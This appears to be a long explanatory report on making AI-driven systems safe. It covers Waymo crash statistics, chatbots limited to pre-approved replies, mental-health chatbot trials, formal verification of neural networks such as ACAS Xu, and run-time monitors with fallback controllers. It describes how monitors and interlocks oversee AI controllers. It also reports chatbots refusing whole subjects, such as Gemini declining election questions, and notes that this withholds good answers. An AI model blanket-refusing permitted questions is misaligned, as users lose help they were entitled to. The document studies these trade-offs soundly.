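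Independent researchers have reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate for all crashes serious enough that a person would probably report them was 68% lower, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their miles.

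The Atlanta row needs more caution. Waymo shows it as a 100% reduction, but human drivers of average safety for the area would have had about a 15% chance of driving those 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. The 3/*n* bound is 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A record of no serious crashes is therefore compatible with cars somewhat less safe than human drivers, although the results from the other cities make this unlikely.

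The mileage is too small to judge deaths. It falls just short of the 300 million miles needed even if there had been none, and there may have been some. Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and says their cause remains unproven. One was probably the crash described in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), which became public in August, after the period these miles cover. If the other two fall within that period, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 23 per billion miles, more than twice the human rate. Two crashes are also fewer than the 2.7 expected at the human rate, so the cars could be safer than human drivers, equally safe or less safe. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to judge fatalities.

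This comparison is rough. The national rate includes freeways, which Waymo's figures exclude. It also counts accidents, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts once in the national rate and twice in Waymo's. Counting vehicles for human drivers too would raise their rate, and Waymo would then need somewhat fewer miles to show that its rate matches theirs.

Who was at fault also matters when counting crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Counting every crash is the fairer way to compare the cars with human drivers, who also get hit by others. An engineer looking for software faults would count only the crashes the software could have prevented, which requires a different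 oracle, or rule for deciding what counts as a failure.

Waymo's 82% figure averages results from many versions of its software. The company pools them because smaller samples would make the results less certain, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total because the service has grown. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the technology may now differ from what drove many of those miles. An average is also of little use for predicting how the cars will perform in rare situations or on other roads. California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure.

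Matching human drivers may not be enough for the public either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human driving. Waymo would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident to show a hundredfold improvement in such accidents by mileage alone. That is more than 100 times what it had driven by June 2026, and it would have to assume that its software behaved the same way throughout.

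## Limiting a system to answers approved in advance

Waymo's cars have to respond to whatever happens on the road, but many systems don't need a new answer every time. Developers can use AI to interpret a request and then take the answer from a list that people have already reviewed in full, so testers only need to find out how often the system picks the wrong answer.

### Replies, actions and grammars

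Developers can restrict whole replies, commands to equipment or other software, or only the form of the output.

| Design | What people approve | What this guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply library | The full text of each reply | Users see only approved text | The reply may not fit the question |
| Action list | Each command and the limits on its settings | The system issues no other command | The command may come at the wrong time or in a harmful order |
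| Fixed grammar | The permitted form of the output | The output has that form | Its content may be false |

With a reply library, a classifier or language model scores each reply by comparing the user's message with the questions that reply is meant to answer. The system sends the reply with the best score if that score is above a threshold, and otherwise declines to answer. A language model that copies out the reply itself might change a word, so it is safer to have the model return only the reply's number and let an ordinary program look up the text. Users then see only approved text, however badly the model performs, unless developers also let the model add its own words, such as a friendly sentence.

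Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service system in effect has an action list, because it can choose only among four commands. It still denies about one refund request in fifty by chance, since "deny the request" is on the list. The risk of a command also depends on its settings. A command to pay a refund is fairly safe with a $50 limit and much less safe with none, and a command to send a message in the system's own words again allows generated answers. Approving each command also does not mean approving every sequence of commands, and ten commands can form a million different six-step sequences. At the level crossing, the list would contain only "red" and "green", and since each is right in some cases, the list by itself gives no protection.

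To enforce a grammar, the decoder works out before each step which tokens could continue the text in the permitted form. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of token *i* is

*p′<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j* ∈ *A*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*

If a grammar ruled out "deny the request" in Hydari and Iqbal's example, the probabilities of the other three commands at a temperature of 1 would rise from 0.637, 0.202 and 0.142 to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. Their order would stay the same, so the model would be no better at distinguishing the right command from the others.

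A grammar that requires a date in answer to the question of when the 2026 US midterm elections take place permits both the correct answer, "November 3, 2026", and a wrong one, "November 4, 2026". Meta's model Muse Spark gave the wrong date twice in a test described in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). A grammar can also cause errors. If it permits only dates, a model that would have written that it did not know has to produce a date instead. Developers can avoid this by making "unknown" one of the permitted outputs. They also need to check that the output is complete, because a model that reaches its length limit may stop partway through the required form.

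### An approved answer to the wrong question

In an invented example, a service receives a million questions, and its library of approved answers has no suitable reply to 2% of them, or 20,000. The system recognises 95% of those and declines to answer. The other 1,000 people each receive an approved answer to a different question. Reviewers approved every sentence in those answers, but not for these people's situations.

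Matching errors add to the total. If the system picks the wrong reply to 0.1% of the 980,000 questions the library covers, another 980 people get an unsuitable answer.

The operator can raise the threshold so that the system declines more often, but it will then also turn away people it could have helped.

| Threshold | Uncovered questions recognised | Uncovered questions that still get an answer | Covered questions declined needlessly |
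|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 4,000 | 4,900 (0.5%) |
| Medium | 95% | 1,000 | 19,600 (2%) |
| High | 99% | 200 | 78,400 (8%) |

The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. A wrong dose can kill a patient, while a wrong opening time for a clinic may waste an afternoon.

A generative chatbot that gave one bad answer in a thousand would also give 1,000 bad answers in a million, but with a library, reviewers can look for the worst cases in advance. With 300 replies and 20 kinds of vulnerable user, for example, a team can consider what would happen if each reply reached each kind of user, a total of 6,000 combinations. Tessa's reviewers read several times that many comments. If a reply would hurt somebody, the team can reword it so that it does little harm even when the system sends it by mistake.

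### Woebot and Therabot

Mental health chatbots offer some evidence on how stored and generated replies compare. Woebot, launched in 2017, guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their negative thoughts. Its makers wrote the conversations in advance. In October 2023 they recruited 160 adults for a two-week trial comparing a scripted version with one that used language models. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

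Both versions asked users what was troubling them, then tried to show that they had understood and asked for confirmation. Users confirmed that the scripted version had understood 178 of 258 problems (69%), against 286 of 292 (98%) for the generative version. Better wording may explain part of the gain, because the generative version also composed its summary of the problem, so the result does not establish that a language model would pick the right stored reply 98% of the time. Any system that uses stored replies can add the same confirmation question as a simple protection, because a user who can answer "no" may catch a mismatch before the advice arrives.

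Users of the two versions were similarly satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot. Only 34% of the people who had the scripted version identified it correctly. The trial was too small to compare the versions reliably, and Woebot Health paid for it and employed the researchers. The language models were also old, from the same family as GPT-3.

Even the generative version kept stored answers for the most dangerous messages. If a classifier detected that a user might intend to harm themselves or someone else, the system withheld the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. This protection works only when the classifier detects the danger.

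After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies, which had already passed automatic checks. They found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. By the 3/*n* rule, such replies could occur as often as about once in 740, and the true limit is probably higher because the replies went to only 81 people. The reviewers also noted four undesirable replies that broke none of these rules. Three were Spanish replies to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told someone who had said only that they were hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A clinician reviewing a script would probably have cut that line, because the next person to receive it might have a drinking problem.

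Woebot Health retired its app on June 30, 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced in April. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). The company faced that expense even though it wrote the app's replies in advance. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether scripted replies are safe or helpful.

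Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College have developed since 2019, composes its own replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial with 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Tessa's designers had thought AI was not ready for people like those in the last group. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

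Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. People on the waiting list also improved, but less, so Therabot accounts for only part of each drop.

Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, personally monitored all the chatbot's messages for problematic replies. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* describes this arrangement as difficult to scale. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI agent was "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The trial is good evidence that generated replies can help people when someone monitors them. It does not show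 whether they help more than scripted replies would, because the comparison group had no chatbot.

### Declining to answer

A reply library is only safe if the system notices when none of its replies fits. Language models vary widely in how often they answer a question when they should admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

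wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

so it leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a rate of 59% when the company tested it for Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

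The rate can also change greatly from one model version to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for an earlier OpenAI model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October, so the 51% and the later 59% are not strictly comparable. An operator who updates the model behind a reply library therefore has to retest how well the new model declines to answer.

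A low hallucination rate does not necessarily make a model useful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to about 57% of those, which is its hallucination rate. A small model called LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%. If a model with that rate answered 20% of the questions correctly, it would give about six wrong answers per hundred questions, half as many as Claude, but would leave most of the questions unanswered.

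These tests measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to choose from a library, so their rates cannot replace the 95% in the invented example. But the results are a good reason not to rely on a model to indicate, without being prompted, that no answer fits. Developers can include "none of these" among the choices, then test the system with questions whose answers they have deliberately left out of the library.

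### Voting questions

Questions about how to vote are well suited to a library of approved replies because officials already publish the answers. De la Fuente and colleagues tested how well chatbots answer them without such a library. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search on.

| Result | English | Spanish |
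|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining answers were mostly correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. The researchers picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results probably overstate the error rate for the whole country. Developers have since released newer models.

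To grade the answers, the researchers had to write a full answer to each of the 150 questions and check it against official sources, which gave them something close to an approved library. A chatbot limited to those 150 texts could still have picked the wrong one, but it couldn't have invented a deadline. Having a translator prepare a Spanish version of each would have removed much of the gap between the languages. AI4Society (2025) proposes election chatbots based on a similar collection of frequent questions and authentic answers.

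Stored answers also go out of date, since a court ruling can change a deadline overnight. DeepSeek's V4 Pro based 20% of its English answers on past elections, and a library that nobody updated would contain the same kind of error. But an official who learns of a new deadline can search the library for the old one and correct it.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) seems to contradict these error rates. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 responses collected early in 2026. The later round covered only three states and two companies' products, and at least 79 of the responses were just lists of links, with no factual claims to check. The study also did not count omissions as errors, and ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

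The same study shows how much a good refusal can help. No chatbot can look up a polling place without the voter's address, and when asked for one, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers. It did so in only 34% of its answers to the other questions, although voters could have used the link there too. In February 2026 Google began replacing many of its written answers about elections with lists of links. This removes the risk of a badly composed answer, but voters received nearly ten links on average and no advice about which one led to the official site.

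Refusing a whole subject is easier than recognising single questions that have no good answer, but it withholds more good answers. During the 2024 UK election, Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about it, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Two years later, in de la Fuente and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave accurate and complete answers to 84% of the English questions, and a blanket refusal would have withheld all of those answers.

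### New situations

Voters ask many of the same questions, but in other fields a large share of questions are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people ask 100,000 different questions, and that the *k*-th most common comes up 1/*k* times as often as the most common one. Replies to the 100 most common questions would cover 43% of what people ask, 1,000 replies would cover 62%, and 10,000 would cover 81%. Reviewers do ten times as much work for each extra 19 percentage points, and they get little feedback on the later replies because people seldom need them.

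People often use AI because they have questions that the library of approved answers does not cover. NASA's engineers could test their bent antennas before using them, but someone who needs advice urgently cannot wait for a review.

A chatbot that declines to answer can refer the user to a person, if one is available. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Jacobson argues that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around" and that carefully tested AI could reach people who have no access to in-person care. For them, a refusal may mean no help, which is a strong argument against limiting such a chatbot to a small library of approved answers. But Jacobson's trial relied on a person to monitor the messages, and a shortage of clinicians also limits how many chatbots they can supervise.

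Moving equipment may have no safe default when the system declines to answer. The crossing's signal can stay red in cases of doubt, but an aircraft on a collision course has no such default, because holding its course may be the worst choice. A short list of approved manoeuvres would keep the system from commanding anything extreme, but it might also leave out the only manoeuvre that would prevent the collision.

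## Proving limits on a learned component before use

An approved list limits which answers a system can give, but not when it gives them. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, has only five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The list does not stop the system from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. For some learned components, engineers can rule out such a mistake with a mathematical proof before putting the component into use. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input in a region, including those nobody thought to test.

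The proof needs a region *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. If *f* is the function that the network computes, the property is

∀*x* ∈ *X*: *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*

or in words, for every input in *X*, the output is in *Y*. For ACAS Xu, *X* might contain every state in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and *Y* every output that ranks some turn above "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* with an output outside *Y*. It either finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time.

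### Working out bounds by hand

The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a network with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each anywhere from 0 to 1, and one hidden unit *h*:

*h* = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*y* = 2*h* + 1

The max function here, known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Many networks use it in every hidden unit. The bounds follow in three steps:

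1. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is smallest at 0 − 1 and largest at 1 − 0, so it lies in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU turns the negative part into 0, so *h* lies in [0, 1].
3. Doubling *h* and adding 1 puts *y* in [1, 3].

If the specification requires *y* to stay below 3.5, these steps prove that it does for infinitely many inputs. The range is exact, because *y* is 1 when the inputs are equal and 3 when *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.

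Interval propagation often gives a range that is too wide. For example, if *x* is in [−1, 1], then *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x*) is always 0. Each term lies in [0, 1], so interval propagation puts the difference in [−1, 1], because it does not account for both terms coming from the same *x*. In a real network, units in one layer share inputs from the previous layer, so the excess tends to grow from layer to layer.

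A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). Interval propagation is sound because its ranges are never too narrow, but they can be too wide, which causes false alarms. If *y* had to stay below 0.4, for example, the method would fail to prove that it does, even though it does. Engineers accept the same trade-off for control software. Astrée, a tool used on aircraft code, checks programs of a few million lines for arithmetic errors and similar faults, with very few false alarms. One such arithmetic error, a number too large for its storage, stopped Ariane 5's computers.

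### Closing the gap

Sloping lines give tighter bounds than fixed ranges. For *x* in [−1, 1], max(0, *x*) is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and never below *x*/2. Using the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2

and swapping the lines gives *y* ≥ −1/2. The range is now half as wide. The best current verifiers carry lines like these through the whole network and adjust the slopes to get the tightest result.

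Splitting the problem removes the rest of the error. If *x* is negative, both terms are 0. Otherwise, both equal *x*. The terms cancel in either case, so *y* is always 0. Branch-and-bound applies this method systematically. It first computes bounds for the whole region. If these do not settle the property, it splits the region or creates two cases, one with a chosen unit on and the other with it off. It then computes new bounds for each part and drops every part it has proved. With enough time, this settles any property of a ReLU network that engineers can write as linear inequalities.

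Proving a limit can take an enormous amount of time, because a network with 300 ReLU units has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of on and off. Verifiers avoid checking most of them, because the bounds often show that a unit stays on or off throughout the region. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

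### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers built a prototype of a possible replacement, with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The prototype selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are too close in height. That network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and gives each advisory a score, where the lowest is best. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any distance, angle or speed, and most combinations never came up.

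Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier called Reluplex for these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex at first ignores the ReLU rule in some units, then repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times. After splitting about a tenth of the units, it could often settle the rest without splitting.

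The team checked ten properties. The times are totals over all the networks checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
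| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large difference in height, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No result | Ran out of time |
| With a large difference in height and "weak left" as the last advisory, the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
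| Advice is consistent within a given region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

These times add up to about ten days. The proofs for an aircraft directly ahead are the most valuable, because they rule out an obviously dangerous answer for every input in the region.

The 35 counterexamples in the second row did not lead to a repair. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the people who investigated this behaviour judged it acceptable. Dropping a property because the network fails it is normally a bad sign, but here the search at least let people find and judge an unexpected behaviour while the networks were still a prototype.

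Reluplex also calculated with rounded numbers to save time. The team monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee the proofs were sound.

Ten properties leave most of a network's behaviour unspecified. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the original table, which ACAS Xu still uses in operation and which has about 90 million states for each previous advisory. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it gives a turn.

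*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* found that networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. That finding and the one by Boniol and colleagues can both be true, because Boniol and colleagues counted every state equally, while a simulation visits some states far more often than others. A disagreement may also be harmless, for example if the network advises a strong left turn instead of a weak one. The percentages do not show how many disagreements could lead to a collision.

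Boniol and colleagues also compressed the table without a network. They used binary decision diagrams, which are like flow charts of yes/no questions that store identical branches only once. Their diagrams leave out the scores but give the same advisory as the table for every state, and they are small enough for onboard computers. Because the advisories are still stored, engineers can check a property against all of them. Where such a table exists, exact compression is worth trying before using an approximation and having to prove limits on it.

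### What current verifiers can settle

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

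*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool also won in 2025, with 2,575 tasks settled. The main track had 16 sets of tasks that year and 24 in 2026, so the difference between the two totals does not measure progress. The time limits are a better sign of how expectations have changed. Reluplex needed hours for many of the ACAS Xu properties, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

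The 94% also depends on the mix of tasks. Almost a third of the tasks use very small networks that classify sentences, and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple settled 46% of all tasks. The table shows the range of networks in the main track, but not which ones the tools verified.

| Task | Parameters (numbers set by training) | Inputs that the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A region described by 30 numbers |
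| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angles and speeds |
| Recognising small pictures with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of 1/255 in every colour value |
| Recognising small pictures with a conventional image network | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to every pixel |
| Recognising large photographs | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 |

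Language models have billions of parameters and are usually transformers, which are hard to verify. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers had to shrink them to make verification feasible.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. In one set of tasks, networks trained this way sort small pictures into ten classes. The developers tested each network on 10,000 pictures, using α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the answer stays right when every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, shifts by up to a stated amount.

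| Largest shift | Network | Right on the original picture | Proved right for every allowed change | No result within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

People would not notice a shift of 2, but the standard network is proven to withstand it on only two thirds of the pictures. The wide network appears less robust, but if all the unsettled cases turned out to be provable for both networks, it would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. The networks trained for shifts of up to 8 misclassify more than 40% of the original pictures, an error rate that would make a level-crossing camera useless regardless of how much had been proven about it.

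### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can contain faults too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and a new tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. A false counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof is worse because engineers could then put a dangerous component into service. The competition therefore includes tasks with known answers, some with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

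Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact when it is rounded. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the specified one, such as 2.9 instead of 3.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, settled 3,108 tasks, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The result is strong, but the fact that AI largely wrote the verifier gives engineers another reason to want proofs they can check separately. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to produce such a proof, so that users do not have to trust the tool itself.

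### Choosing what to prove

A proof is only as useful as its property. Most properties for image networks concern small changes: if a picture has colour values *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, every picture with values *x*<sub>*i*</sub> such that

|*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ ε for every *i*

must get the same label. Engineers can write this without defining a pedestrian or a car, which makes it convenient but also limits its value. Snow on the track changes the picture by far more than any ε in the table above. And if the crossing's camera misses a snow-covered car, a proof of this property would establish only that it also misses the car in every slightly altered version of the picture.

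To prove that the camera reports every pedestrian, engineers would need to define a region *X* containing all pictures of pedestrians, which they cannot do for the same reason they cannot fully specify the detector. Some researchers use a second network to generate the pictures. In one VNN-COMP task, five numbers control a generated view of the road with a vehicle ahead. One sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. The verifier has to prove that another network estimates the distance correctly for every picture in a range. This covers realistic changes, but only those the generator can produce. Another task covers camera movements in a room, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

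Researchers have tried a similar method with sentences. For one task, they took questions that people might ask a chatbot, including medical ones, and reworded each in many ways. A language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a question. The verifier then tried to prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the same class. A network like this could decide when a chatbot should send a stored reply, as Woebot's classifier did for messages about self-harm. But a new wording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers or any advice that the chatbot generates afterward.

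Control software is easier to check in one respect, because the programming language defines some useful properties. For example, the static analyzer Astrée can look for numeric overflow without anyone writing a specification. For a neural network, most properties that matter for safety depend on what its output means, so people have to specify them.

### From the component to the system

Limits on each output do not necessarily keep a system safe. Suppose engineers prove that a steering network never moves a car sideways by more than 10 centimetres in one step. If the network moves the car 10 centimetres to the right at every step, it stays within the limit, but the car is 2 metres off course after 20 steps.

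To exclude this, the proof has to include the car's motion. Let *g*(*s*, *u*) be the state that follows when the car is in state *s* and receives command *u*. Engineers look for a set *S* of safe states such that

∀*s* ∈ *S*: *g*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) ∈ *S*

A car that starts in *S* then stays in *S*, however many steps it takes. VNN-COMP includes tasks of this type, in which two to six numbers describe the state and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A related competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks combined with the equipment they control (Sasaki et al., 2026).

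Such proofs assume that *g* describes the real car. On ice, the car may leave *S* even though the proof contains no error. A proof about ACAS Xu likewise assumes that the measured distance is right, and the 737 MAX accidents began with a false sensor reading. Bloomfield and Rushby add that systems often fail because their boundary was drawn too narrowly, so that the analysis left out the people and organisations around the equipment.

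### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building AI systems in general around proofs of this kind. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. In the steering example, *g* is a tiny world model and the safe states are the specification.

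Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". In their view, engineers can rely on avoiding faults only if they thoroughly understand a system's environment and requirements and can show that developers implemented those requirements correctly. They consider this infeasible for AI at present and prefer to surround the learned component with simpler protective systems.

Engineers can prove properties of a network without understanding its inner workings. α,β-CROWN, for example, does this for networks whose weights no reviewer can interpret. But engineers also have to understand the system's surroundings well enough to write the world model, which is much easier for some systems than for others. A few equations describe two aircraft in flight fairly well, but for a chatbot like Tessa, the model would have to predict how a sentence about calories affects a reader who may have anorexia.

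Verifiers have improved since 2024. In 2026, for example, VNN-COMP introduced a new language for stating properties, which lets engineers compare a network's outputs for two inputs and so require that a larger input never lowers the output. These advances make proofs more practical for small controllers whose surroundings engineers can already model, but they do not make it easier to write a world model or a specification for a system that gives advice in words.

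## Checking actions while the system runs

A proof made before use holds only if engineers have described the system's surroundings correctly. They can add protection by checking actions during operation, in the situation that has actually arisen. In the usual design, a controller that nobody fully trusts proposes an action, and a separate, simpler run-time monitor checks the action before it takes effect or watches its effect on the equipment. If the action fails the check, a fallback takes over, such as braking to a stop. The engineers in Harper's summary had a similar arrangement in mind when they recommended putting an interlock around AI.

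### ELEKTRA

One of the first systems of this kind, ELEKTRA, used AI in the monitor instead of the controller. ELEKTRA was an electronic railway interlocking that Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985. An interlocking controls signals and points so that two trains never get permission to use the same piece of track. The developers designed ELEKTRA's two channels differently so that both would be unlikely to contain the same fault. A conventional program in one channel worked out the commands, and a rule-based expert system called a "safety bag" checked them in the other.

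*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype of the safety bag with about 100 to 200 rules. A monitor can be this small because it doesn't have to plan train movements and only has to recognise forbidden commands, such as a green signal for a route whose points are still moving. The fallback is also simple, because a signal can stay red when the safety bag rejects a command.

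The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by the time Kantz and Koza published *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (1995). This is evidence that the design was practical, but it doesn't show how often the systems failed. The safety bag, like other expert systems, could also have gaps in its rules.

### The Simplex switching rule

Trains can wait at a red signal, but most moving equipment needs a fallback that can steer or brake. The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the advanced controller's job.

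Let *S* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Let *R*(*x*) be every state the system could reach from its present state *x* before the next check, whatever the advanced controller commands. The switching rule is then:

- if *R*(*x*) ⊆ *S*, the advanced controller stays in charge;
- otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

*S* is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car 5 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second has not crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash.

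Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, list what engineers have to show when they add an AI controller to equipment and keep the old control software as the fallback:

1. The monitor detects that the system is leaving its permitted bounds and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old software can avoid an unsafe state from there.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail, for example by overloading a computer they share.

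None of these claims is about the inner workings of the AI, so in principle it could even keep learning during operation. Winther and Fredriksen prefer monitoring the state of the equipment to judging each command, because this leaves the AI more freedom. But monitoring the state works only if the equipment changes slowly enough. Operators of a chemical plant may have minutes to respond while a tank heats up, whereas in a car there may be less than a second.

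### Shields

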